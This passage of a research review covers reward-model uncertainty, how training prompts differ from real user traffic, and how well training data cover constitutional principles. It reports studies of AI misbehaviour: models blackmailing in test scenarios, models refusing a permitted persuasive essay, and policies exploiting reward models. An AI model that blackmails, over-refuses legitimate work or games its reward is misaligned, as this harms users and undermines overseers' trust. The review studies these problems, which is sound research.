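A multiplier ranks responses by uncertainty, but it does not measure how often the score will be wrong by a given amount. Conformal prediction estimates this frequency by checking predictions on data held out from training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict several quantiles of a response's rating. They use a held-out fifth of the training data to determine how wide an interval must be to contain the true rating at least 90% of the time. During reinforcement learning, responses with wide intervals would have less influence on the policy.

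The published experiments test only the prediction step, on three datasets of rated responses. For each method, Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test examples with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the model explained. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the model explained 54.3% of the variation in the half selected by their method, 52.7% with the best alternatives, 39.5% with an ensemble and 35.7% in a random half. Pan and colleagues did not deliberately shift the prompts or responses, and they warn that a severe shift during training could make the intervals unreliable.

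In the chatbot example, the 90% guarantee applies to the average over a mix of questions like that in the held-out data. Suppose medication questions make up 1% of that data, and the intervals miss the true rating for all of them but contain it for 90.9% of the other questions. The overall rate is then 90%, which meets the guarantee. In deployment, where medication accounts for 10% of questions, the overall rate falls to about 82%, and the rate for medication questions is still zero. Weighting the held-out examples by their density ratios could correct the average, but the developer would first have to estimate those ratios.

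### How large should the penalty be?

Once a developer has an uncertainty estimate, it is unclear how much to subtract from the score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several existing rules from one formula. They treat the reward as a random variable and let an adversary shift its distribution towards low values, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence. The resulting score is

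−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β sets the adversary's cost. As β grows, this approaches the mean reward. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest reward that any member of an ensemble gives. If the reward has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and the other two at −1, so the mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.64. With β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.18 and the Gaussian version gives 0.28. With β = 0.1, they give −0.84 and −2.6. Since −2.6 is lower than any model's score, the Gaussian version can be much too low when a few models strongly disagree with the rest.

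The formula also suggests a harsher penalty for poor coverage than the linear theory does. Zhu and colleagues' penalty is proportional to the multiplier, so it is ten times as large for the warning as for the source. A variance penalty is proportional to the multiplier's square, so it is about 100 times as large for the warning. The paper is theoretical and includes no test on shifted prompts or responses. It stresses that the penalty is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate behind it.

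### When the features miss a distinction

The strongest reason to doubt these measures is that they use features from the model whose reliability is in question. Suppose a reward model computes the same features for an answer recommending an adult dose whether the patient is an adult or a child. The multiplier is then the same for both patients, and it is low if the data contain many comparisons about adults. The true rewards may be very different, but the error bound leaves out this difference because it assumes that the reward depends only on the model's features. If the model had a feature for adult doses given to children, and no recorded pair differed in it, the multiplier for the child would be infinite.

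Removing or merging features can never raise the multiplier, because the multiplier is a maximum over possible rewards and fewer features allow fewer rewards. A reward model that makes fewer distinctions can therefore appear better covered by the same data.

An information bottleneck may make this worse, because training encourages the model to discard the patient's age if it never affected the recorded preferences. But richer features are not an easy solution, because Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's features did not reliably correspond to responses that exploited the model.

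Zhang and colleagues argue that pre-training gives language models general features, so the preference data mainly affects the last layer's weights. They cite experiments in which retraining only the last layer made networks less reliant on misleading cues. These experiments are good evidence that the features often retain useful distinctions, but they cannot show that the features retain a particular distinction. Reward-model training also usually adjusts the earlier layers, so the preference data can change the features as well as the last layer's weights.

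An ensemble helps if its members make different distinctions. If one model separates adult from child doses and the others do not, their scores may disagree. But all the models may agree on the wrong score, as in Formenti and colleagues' ensemble, especially if they share a pre-trained network and a preference dataset. Hahami and colleagues calculate that an ensemble of five estimates the variance with a relative error of about 71%. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take 201 models.

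Using features from another model is a more direct solution. If a medical language model distinguishes the two doses, adding its features to the reward model's can only raise the multiplier, so the measure becomes more conservative. But many of the extra features won't matter to raters, and with more features than comparisons, M is no longer invertible and most new answers look uncovered. The result also describes what a model with those features could learn from the data, and the deployed reward model may still ignore the child's age.

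Miao and colleagues tested a limited version of this approach. They used InfoRM's features to monitor policies trained against a standard reward model, and stopping training when outliers became common improved the results. However, both reward models learned from the same preference data, so they could still miss the same problems.

Checking calibration on a held-out domain can test for the blind spot because it compares scores with new human judgments instead of relying on the features to reveal the error. The developer would leave all medication questions out of training and calibration, then check how often the 90% intervals contain raters' scores for them. Random held-out examples, like those of Pan and colleagues, can't test this because they have the same mix as the training data. The test needs few labels, since 100 independently rated answers give a standard error of about three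 percentage points if the true rate is 90%. If the intervals contain only 60% of the ratings, the uncertainty estimate has clearly failed on medication. If they contain 90%, the estimate works for similar medication questions, but the developer would still have to assume that it works for a domain with no labels.

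## Comparing training prompts with what users ask

A developer has to find an uncovered domain before collecting labels for it. The theory offers little help, because most of it assumes a single distribution of prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that allowing for two distributions would add another coefficient to their bounds, and the developer would still have to estimate it. In practice, people look for uncovered domains by comparing samples of text.

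### Mapping a gap

A developer can start by drawing random samples of equal size from the training prompts and from deployment traffic, mixing them, and sorting the mixture into clusters of similar prompts. If a cluster contains 1% of the training sample and 10% of the deployment sample, its density ratio is about 10. The developer then reads prompts from the clusters with the highest ratios, particularly those that contain only deployment prompts. Mixing the samples before clustering is important because, if the clusters came from the training prompts alone, each deployment prompt would go into the nearest one, and questions about insulin pumps could go unnoticed in a cluster about mobile phones.

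The clustering usually relies on embeddings, which place prompts with similar content close together. *WildVis* (2024) describes a tool that maps the embeddings of two public chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Researchers collected WildChat by offering free access to OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes largely from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on two models' answers to the same prompt. WildChat had an isolated cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had clusters about chemistry.

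Embeddings can also group prompts by wording instead of purpose. To avoid this, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, had a language model write a short description of each prompt and embedded the descriptions. They based this step partly on Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. They also had a model arrange the clusters into broader categories, but the result was inconsistent, so they moved 13% of the clusters by hand. Categories can also come from outside the data, as when researchers map agent tasks to lists of occupations.

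A small cluster can look like a gap in the training data by chance. Suppose a cluster contains three deployed prompts and no training prompts. If that kind of prompt were equally common in both sources, all three would still come from deployment one time in eight. With hundreds of clusters, this will happen to some, so it's worth drawing a second sample to check the apparent gaps.

### How granularity changes the answer

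*Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) measures the coverage of a set of instructions by placing them on a two-dimensional map, dividing it into 500 × 500 cells, and counting the cells with more than one instruction. If 20,000 instructions were scattered at random across the map, only about 760 of the 250,000 cells, or 0.3%, would count as covered. On a 50 × 50 grid, the same instructions would cover 99.7% of the cells. Repetition can also raise measured coverage on the fine grid. A set of 10,000 instructions and a near-copy of each would cover almost 10,000 cells.

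Finer categories also make two samples look more different than they are. If two samples of 1,000 prompts come from the same source, the total variation distance between their category shares is typically about 5% with ten equally common categories and about 35% with 400, entirely by chance. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, estimate this noise by repeatedly splitting one dataset into random halves and measuring the distance between them. The distance between two datasets is evidence of a real difference only if it is clearly larger than this noise.

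Jung and colleagues tried between 100 and 600 clusters and settled on 400 as a compromise, because more clusters gave more specific topics but left fewer prompts in each. The right number depends on the purpose. For a developer who cares about safety, prompts should be in separate clusters if the difference between them changes what a good answer is. Questions about adult and child doses should be separate even if the embeddings put them together, while twenty clusters of poems about different animals could probably be merged.

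### Early comparisons

InstructGPT's developers avoided much of the gap by training on prompts that people had sent to earlier models. A year later, *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared research datasets with users' requests on a larger scale. The study used 2,911 English datasets from the Hugging Face platform and 94,145 excerpts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. GPT-4 generated a free-form label for the task in each excerpt, which produced 13,783 task types. The team then had to merge labels such as "cooking tips" and "cooking advice".

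Question answering and text classification made up more than two thirds of the research datasets, whereas almost all ShareGPT requests were for free-form text. Over 80% of the datasets drew on Wikipedia or news. Advice, design and planning each accounted for 2.5% to 3% of the requests, and researchers had largely neglected these tasks or studied them in a different form. The two sets of shares are not quite comparable. Each research dataset counts once regardless of size, but a long ShareGPT conversation can count several times because the team used a version that splits long conversations into pieces.

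In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared datasets without sorting prompts into categories. They fine-tuned a language model on the prompts from one dataset and measured how well it predicted the prompts in another, reasoning that one dataset covers another if it helps to predict it. A model trained on WildChat predicted the prompts in ShareGPT and the crowdsourced Open Assistant dataset better than any other model except those trained on the dataset being predicted.

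Such scores rank training sets for one target, but they can't show which of two targets a training set covers better. Suh and Chang measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, for models trained to imitate users. A model trained on WildChat had a perplexity of 6.4 on WildChat's test prompts and 5.4 on those of HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. The perplexity on HH-RLHF is lower because its prompts are more predictable, not because WildChat covers them better than its own. A model trained on HH-RLHF had a perplexity of 4.5 on the same HH-RLHF prompts.

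### How easily a classifier can tell datasets apart

Suh and Chang also trained classifiers to guess which of seven public datasets a conversation came from. They hid the assistant's responses and removed giveaways such as the placeholders that replace names in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Accuracy was 53%, compared with 14% for random guessing. HH-RLHF was the easiest to recognise.

A classifier's accuracy puts a lower limit on the distance between two datasets. With equal numbers of examples from each, no classifier can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of text. So an accuracy of a implies that

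TV ≥ 2a − 1.

The classifier distinguished two releases of WildChat with 62.8% accuracy, so they are at least 0.26 apart. Its accuracy on ShareGPT and HH-RLHF was 97.1%, so those are at least 0.94 apart. The classifier can also use differences in style, so this doesn't mean that 94% of ShareGPT's questions are missing from HH-RLHF.

Suh and Chang tested how much topic, task, type of follow-up and length explain the differences between datasets. They selected subsets of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT that matched on all four. The classifier's accuracy at telling two datasets apart fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%. When they instead matched the datasets on the classifier's scores, most of the differences in topic, task and follow-up type also disappeared. Training data can therefore have the same mix of topics as deployment and still differ from it in other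 ways.

Some of the remaining differences may not matter, such as a habit of writing "pls". But across 21 pairs of datasets, the easier two datasets were to tell apart, the worse a model trained to imitate the users in one predicted the users in the other (correlation 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the base model). These models write users' messages, so the result does not show that an assistant's answers would get worse.

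The classifier can also help reduce a gap. Suh and Chang selected training conversations from six datasets in proportion to the classifier's odds that each came from a seventh, the target. With HH-RLHF as the target, training on 20,000 conversations chosen this way gave lower perplexity than training on 40,000 chosen at random.

### The LENS study

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, by Seegmiller and Preum, gives the most direct evidence on whether such differences make answers worse. Their framework, LENS, compares two copies of the same base model on prompts from WildChat. One copy is trained on prompts and responses from a different period, user group or place than the test prompts. The other, called the oracle, is trained on data that match the test prompts. GPT-4o judges which copy answers 100 test prompts better.

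The study covers 192 such settings. For the 64 that concern time, Seegmiller and Preum divided the log into twelve equal parts, which they call months. They trained one copy on data up to a given month and the oracle on data up to a later month, then tested both on prompts from that later month. Another 56 settings come from eight user groups, defined by when people first used the service and how many prompts they sent per day. The remaining 72 come from nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

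Training three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets produced 81 models. Each set had 5,000 or 10,000 examples. The paper reaches its total of 4.68 million training prompts by counting each set once for every setting and base model that uses it, and the log contained only 479,000 suitable English prompts.

Seegmiller and Preum used four measures of shift, each with 1,000 prompts from either side. MAUVE sorts the embeddings of both samples into clusters, which gives two lists of shares, P and Q. For every λ between 0 and 1 it forms the mixture

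R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

and plots exp(−c KL(P‖R)) against exp(−c KL(Q‖R)), where c is a constant, usually 5. The score is the area under this curve. It is 1 if the shares are identical and close to 0 if the samples have no clusters in common. Since R includes some of both distributions, a cluster that is missing from one of them does not make the calculation break down.

MAUVE compares the overall mix of requests, so the score can be high even when a rare kind of request has a high density ratio. In the chatbot example, with the three kinds of request as clusters, the score is about 0.94, even though medication questions have a density ratio of 10. In the study, random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

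The Δ-score is the probability that a random test prompt is more typical of the training prompts than a random training prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words the samples share. The last measure is the perplexity of the model trained on the shifted data, computed on the test prompts. The table gives average results for every measure except perplexity, which hardly distinguished the shifted prompts from random samples.

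| | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons that the model with shifted training data lost to the oracle. It does not mean that answer quality fell by 73%, and the judge could have considered both answers good. With 16% ties, two equally good models would each lose about 42% of the time, so the 44% loss rate for time is a small effect. The results for user groups and places are far from what two equally good models would produce.

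User groups differed less than time periods as measured by MAUVE, yet the models lost twice as often in the user-group settings. MAUVE therefore doesn't reliably show which kind of shift will do more harm. It was more informative within the time settings, where both the measured shift and the losses tended to grow with the gap between training and testing.

Part of the explanation is that the oracles in the time settings were less closely matched to the test data. When a model trained on months 0 to 3 is compared with an oracle trained on months 0 to 7, half of the oracle's data come from the same months as the model's, and only an eighth from the test month. In the user-group and place settings, all of the oracle's data come from the target population. The model and its oracle are therefore much more alike in the time settings, which would make the losses smaller even if the shift in prompts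 did equal harm.

Another possible confound is which model wrote the responses. According to Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 produced 76% of WildChat's conversations and GPT-4 the rest, but from January 2024 GPT-4 produced more than half. An oracle trained on later months may therefore have won because it learned from better responses. The difference between the models also affects more than quality. In *Value Drifts* (2025), a sample of WildChat conversations that took no side on a contested topic consisted mainly of refusals, a pattern that came from GPT-3.5.

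A difference in response quality can't explain the results for user groups and places, because those comparisons run in both directions. If one group's data contained better responses, the model trained on them would win on both groups' prompts. That would raise the loss rate in one direction and lower it in the other, leaving the average near the baseline.

Repeated prompts are a more plausible cause. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates and kept the oracle's training prompts separate from the test prompts, but the same people could have written prompts in both sets. In a sample they read, one template from high-volume users appeared several times. Their examples from Massachusetts and Pennsylvania include requests for stories about a character in one television series and scripts about college football, which suggests that a few people with particular hobbies may account for much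 of a region's data. One example from Paris is in French, although the study was meant to cover only English.

An oracle trained on near-copies of the test prompts has an advantage that would not extend to new users from the same place. But repetition may not explain a result as lopsided as 87% to 2%. Loss rates varied little between settings, even though low-volume users sent more varied prompts. Testing the oracle on people absent from its training data would help settle this.

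### What preference datasets contain

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) mostly examined which situations the preference dataset HH-RLHF covers, by labelling the human values in its texts. Five researchers assigned one of seven values to each of 6,501 texts. Information seeking accounted for 37% and wisdom or knowledge for 31%, but justice and human or animal rights for only 3%. The team then trained a classifier, which was about 80% accurate, to label the whole dataset. Because the researchers labelled rejected responses as well as preferred ones, the percentages show which values came up rather than which ones raters favoured.

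*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared the content of three datasets, using only conversations in which the user makes a claim. The HH-RLHF conversations were mainly about factual matters, while Community Alignment had more conversations about morality, relationships and how users see themselves. Chatbot Arena had more users who seemed unwilling to change their minds. A model trained only on HH-RLHF would therefore get fewer examples of someone asking for reassurance about a quarrel.

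Jung and colleagues mapped 135,634 votes that the same website, by then called LMArena, collected between April and July 2025. Programming and software accounted for about 30% of the prompts. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and 205 were questions about how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry". Visitors picked a winner for 79% of the greetings, even though the responses often barely differed. A model trained on these votes would learn from many arbitrary choices.

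The mix of prompts also affects which model appears best. For most topics, the ranking of models was similar to the overall ranking, with correlations above 0.93 for the closest topics. For data processing and analysis, the correlation was only 0.60, and three of Anthropic's Claude models ranked in the top five, although none was in the overall top 20.

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured which traits raters reward. They had a language model decide which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, and compared its choices with the human votes. Their score multiplies the share of pairs that differ in the trait by the agreement beyond chance, 2p − 1, where p is the share of those pairs in which voters chose the response with more of the trait. For example, if 80% of pairs differ in length and voters choose the longer response in 60% of those, the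 score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

That is the score for longer responses in Chatbot Arena. Structured formatting scored 0.17, and factual correctness 0.11. Concise responses scored −0.09 and refusals −0.05. These are correlations, so voters may have liked something else about the longer responses, such as their detail.

In another dataset, MultiPref, several raters judged the same pairs. The score for longer responses was 0.30 and 0.32 for two sets of human experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Because the prompts and responses were identical, the difference can only come from who was judging, and comparing prompts would not reveal it.

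Movva and colleagues, in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found larger disagreements between datasets. Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, while the raters for HH-RLHF disliked them. LMArena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Their method also separates the preferences a dataset could measure from those its raters expressed. If no two responses to the same prompt differ in tone, the dataset cannot show which tone raters prefer, however many prompts it covers.

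*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) formally defines missing preferences. It represents what a user wants as a direction, v = (cos θ, sin θ), whose components are the weights on helpfulness and length. The preference coverage gap is the set of all directions that are not close to any in the training data.

Suppose a long answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for length, and a short one scores 0.7 and 0.2. A user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.6 would prefer the long answer, by 1.18 to 0.68. A user who gives helpfulness the same weight but dislikes length, with a weight of −0.6, would prefer the short answer, by 0.44 to 0.10. If every rater resembled the first user, the data could include all of the second user's questions and still teach the model to answer them badly.

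Mao and colleagues address this by generating answers for several nearby preferences that the data cover better, then choosing the one that best suits the user's actual preference. For preferences that were rare in training, this method beat generating the same number of answers directly for the actual preference in up to 69% of comparisons. It relies on a reward model to score answers correctly even for these rare preferences, so it assumes that the reward model covers them adequately.

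### How well public logs represent real use

Most researchers outside the companies that run chatbots have to use public logs, such as WildChat, as a substitute for deployment traffic. They fine-tune models on WildChat, build benchmarks from it and replay its conversations to predict how a new model will misbehave, so biases in WildChat can affect many results.

The service behind WildChat was free and required no account. In the first million conversations, 22% of users' internet addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic, and most of these were sexual. OpenAI's filter flagged messages in WildChat at twice the rate it did in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Users of a company's customer-service chatbot would presumably behave differently.

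*Adopt != Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson analysed the conversations of about 12,000 Copilot users between April and September 2024, and used a language model to label the subject of each conversation. The table shows some of the results for people who used each service on ten days or fewer. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the density ratio for a developer who trains on WildChat and deploys to people like these Copilot users.

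| Subject | WildChat | Copilot | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% | 0.16 |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% | 0.35 |
| Entertainment | 2.8% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Shopping | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.8 |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |

WildChat users resembled Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones. Hicke and Tomlinson suggest this is because people found the service through Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. WildChat also contains many prompts that appear to be automated, such as thousands of translation requests with the same template. Such prompts became so common that the comparison uses only conversations from before September 2024.

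Copilot is also a skewed standard because it was part of a search engine, and simple look-ups made up 62% of its conversations at the start of the period. The choice of categories affects the comparison too. Zhao and colleagues classified 6.7% of a sample of English WildChat conversations as coding, less than half the share of programming in the table, though the two studies also used different releases of the data.

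The Copilot data also show how an old log can stop reflecting what users ask. Within six months, the share of simple look-ups fell from 62% to 49%, and requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Most of the change came from new users with different habits, while individual users changed very little. A developer who wants to know what next year's users will ask should therefore look separately at people who joined recently, instead of following long-standing users over time.

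A poor choice of chat log can distort tests as well as training. Suh and Chang trained models on different logs to simulate users, then had them ask the same assistant for help with the same math problems. The assistant solved 9.6% of the problems when the simulated users were trained on WildChat and 26.8% when they were trained on ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations.

Anthropic's work with Clio and OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* examine the companies' own traffic, so they need no substitute for it. But a usage study covers only what users ask, not the training prompts. A company could sort its training prompts into the same categories and publish each category's share of training prompts and of user traffic without releasing any prompts. Outsiders could then calculate a density ratio for each category, though they would miss differences within categories, such as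 those Suh and Chang's classifier detected.

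## Coverage of written principles

Constitutional training can leave gaps between training prompts and users' requests. A principle such as "do not deceive the user" applies to questions that nobody thought to collect, but the model still learns from examples, and someone has to choose the prompts in which the principle comes up.

### From principles to training examples

In constitutional training, a model uses written principles to rewrite or compare responses to a set of prompts. In Bai and colleagues' original method, each judgment uses one randomly drawn principle. Constitutional training makes labels very cheap, but it doesn't change which prompts are in the set.

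Suppose one of a constitution's 20 principles requires advice about medicines to suit the patient's age, and one prompt in 500 concerns a child's medicine. In 100,000 comparisons, the judge uses this principle about 5,000 times, but only about ten of those comparisons involve a child's medicine. If the two answers treat age differently in half of the ten, the principle determines the label in only five comparisons, although a log showing 5,000 uses would make it look well covered. Doubling the number of comparisons would add about five more useful examples, while writing 1,000 prompts about children's medicines and judging them all by this principle would add about 500.

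A developer can't tell from the labels alone whether a principle decided a comparison. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes two lists of principles that different language models inferred from the same human preference data. One list was largely about empathy and relationships, and the other about practical advice and managing the conversation, yet they predicted held-out choices with nearly equal accuracy (65.7% and 66.0%). The developer could check whether a principle decided a comparison by having the judge repeat it without the principle.

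Some developers choose prompts with the principles in mind. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used questions on controversial subjects and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, so that the principles would not be trivial to follow. On similar test prompts, untrained models checked their drafts against the principles and revised between 21% and 99% of the drafts, depending on the model. If a model keeps most of its drafts, the principles have little effect on its answers.

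Kutasov and colleagues instead started from the constitution when they built the advice chats described earlier. They divided the text into sections, and Claude wrote a scenario for each, turned it into a user's message and improved the message. Claude then answered under an instruction to follow the constitution, and rewrote the answer with the relevant section in view. A model trained on the resulting chats misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios. Without the step that improved the user's message, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, close to the original model's 22%. The prompts were drawn from the whole constitution with or without that rewrite, so covering the constitution did little to reduce misbehavior unless the answers were also good.

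### Counting the cases

Coverage of a constitution could mean that the data contain examples of each principle being applied, of each pair of principles in conflict, or of each principle being applied in each domain where people use the model. A constitution with 20 principles has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The table also shows the counts for OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) divides the Model Spec into 225 clauses.

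| What the data should include | 20 principles | 225 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Each principle | 20 | 225 |
| Each principle in each of 10 domains | 200 | 2,250 |
| Each pair in conflict | 190 | 25,200 |
| Each pair in conflict in each of 10 domains | 1,900 | 252,000 |

Guo and Wolfe's own test set targets only the first row. It has 596 prompts, or between two and three per clause, and OpenAI's models complied with the spec on 72% to 89% of them. Two or three prompts provide very little evidence about any one clause. If a model passes three independent prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for similar prompts is still 63%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Guo and Wolfe also warn that the scores are not weighted by importance or by how often each situation arises in real use.

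Even the largest number in each column is too small in some ways. A set of 20 principles also has 1,140 groups of three that could conflict, and one example may not settle how to resolve a conflict between two principles. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 language models to compare values in the abstract and allowed them to answer that it depends or that the two matter equally. The models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. If the right balance between honesty and kindness depends on the circumstances, one example of a conflict between them covers only one set of circumstances.

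The count is too large in another way, because models already follow some principles well. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics under different constitutions. Scores for beneficence (acting for the patient's good) started high and barely changed, while those for autonomy and justice changed the most. A developer would probably learn more from extra cases about autonomy than from the same number about beneficence.

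The number of principles depends on how a reader divides the text. Claude's current constitution is 20,000 words long, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. One reader might divide it into 50 principles and another into 500, which would raise the number of pairs of principles from 1,225 to 124,750.

### A stress test of model specifications

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations with users. This was less than 3% of the 5.5 million possible pairs. Three models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user wants an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about two 14-year-old shoplifters, which sets creativity against moral instruction.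 The team also generated variants in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. Over 410,000 scenarios remained after they removed refusals and incomplete attempts, and they identified 300,000 that were different enough from one another to produce different behaviour.

Twelve models answered each scenario: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each of the scenario's two values, Claude 4 Opus described a range of responses, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and each answer received the score of the description it matched. Disagreement is measured by the standard deviation of the models' scores on each value, taking the larger of the two. If six models score 1 and six score 5 on a value, the standard deviation is 2, above the threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement. Most of the models diverged substantially on more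 than 70,000 scenarios.

The team then checked the five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. Because o3 was one of the five models tested, it also judged its own answers. In 1.1% of random scenarios, all five models gave answers that broke the spec or were ambiguous. This rate rose to 5.1% in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. It was 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement and 9.7% at the highest.

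These ratios apply only to scenarios in which every model failed. At least one model failed in 23.9% of random scenarios and 82.1% of those with strong disagreement, which is 3.4 times the rate. Some of that increase is expected because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. When five different answers all fail, the spec may be at fault. For example, it requires models to assume good intentions but also to avoid assisting harm. If a request could serve either research or an attack, a judge can object to both helping and refusing. More training examples cannot fix such a case until someone decides which rule takes priority.

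### What disagreement misses

Disagreement between models is a convenient way to look for gaps because nobody has to know the right answer, but it cannot reveal cases where the models agree on a wrong one. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because, under the spec, models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. A search for disagreement would miss the problem whether the refusal or the spec was wrong. It also tends to miss a single model that differs from the rest. If eleven models score 3 and one scores 6, the standard deviation is only 0.83, so the team looked for outliers separately.

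Because scenarios with little disagreement are more common, they can contain many of the failures. Suppose 90% of scenarios have low disagreement and 10% have high disagreement, and every model fails in 0.7% of the first group and 9.7% of the second. The low-disagreement group would then contain about 39% of the scenarios in which every model fails.

The failure rates also depend heavily on the judges, who agreed with one another only 68% to 77% of the time. Counting a failure whenever a single judge objects raises the rate at high disagreement from 9.7% to 49.4%. The ratios are a better guide than the rates to which clauses people should reread.

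These figures are not failure rates for real users. The values came from real conversations but were paired at random, so a conflict that nobody encounters counts as much as a common one. The scenarios also leave out many of the most dangerous requests, because the models that wrote them often refused to produce those. To set priorities for training, a developer would need to know how often each conflict occurs in deployment traffic.

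### Learning the reasons

A model that understands why its principles hold might need far fewer examples. A nurse who knows why children need smaller doses can work out what to check before giving a child an unfamiliar drug. Several recent experiments test this idea by leaving something out of training, but they differ in whether they leave out a domain, a principle or a type of situation.

The evidence is best for missing domains. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations that combined 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, with 12 domains. In one experiment at OpenAI, they replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded good conduct. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated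 to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. A separate control that used conversations from all the domains but rewarded general helpfulness produced no significant gain on any of ten representative tests. The benefit therefore depended on what the training rewarded. However, the training rewarded good behaviour, so the experiment does not show that the model learned the reasons for it.

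Bell and colleagues trained models to draft an answer, criticise it against a list of principles and revise it. Each training prompt came with 8 to 15 principles from a pool of 125, and the tests used new principles. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, a judge model preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original models given the same principles. The range was 63.0% to 90.5% for medical principles and 51.5% to 82.4% for financial ones, two domains that training had not covered. The new principles were in the prompt each time, so this is evidence that a model can learn to apply an unfamiliar rule, though it still has to be given the rule.

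In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would follow rules it had only read about in training. They trained models on documents about a seven-clause charter for assigning ships' crews to trading runs, then fine-tuned them on examples that required only five of the clauses. The models learned those five almost perfectly. On the other two, the documents raised adherence from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without showing anyone applying them. The clauses were fairly arbitrary (one gave priority to the crew with fewer runs that year), so a model could not easily have inferred one from the reasons for another. Still, the result suggests that leaving a principle out of the demonstrations is riskier than leaving out a domain.

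Only one of these experiments isolates the effect of giving reasons. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other four rules from a rule to favour America. The three versions behaved much alike on tests of honesty and misconduct, both before and after further training that rewarded them for breaking a rule. The study trained each version only once, and its reasons were rather strange, such as avoiding harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. Better reasons might generalise better. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and colleagues, which found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret those rules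 to excuse a violation.

Kutasov and colleagues' results favour training on reasons, but their experiments changed more than one thing at a time. Their largest document experiment combined texts about Claude's constitution with fictional stories of AIs behaving well, none of them written about the test scenarios. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In smaller experiments, the improvement from this kind of training persisted through reinforcement learning. But the stories showed good conduct as well as the thinking behind it, and the researchers say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

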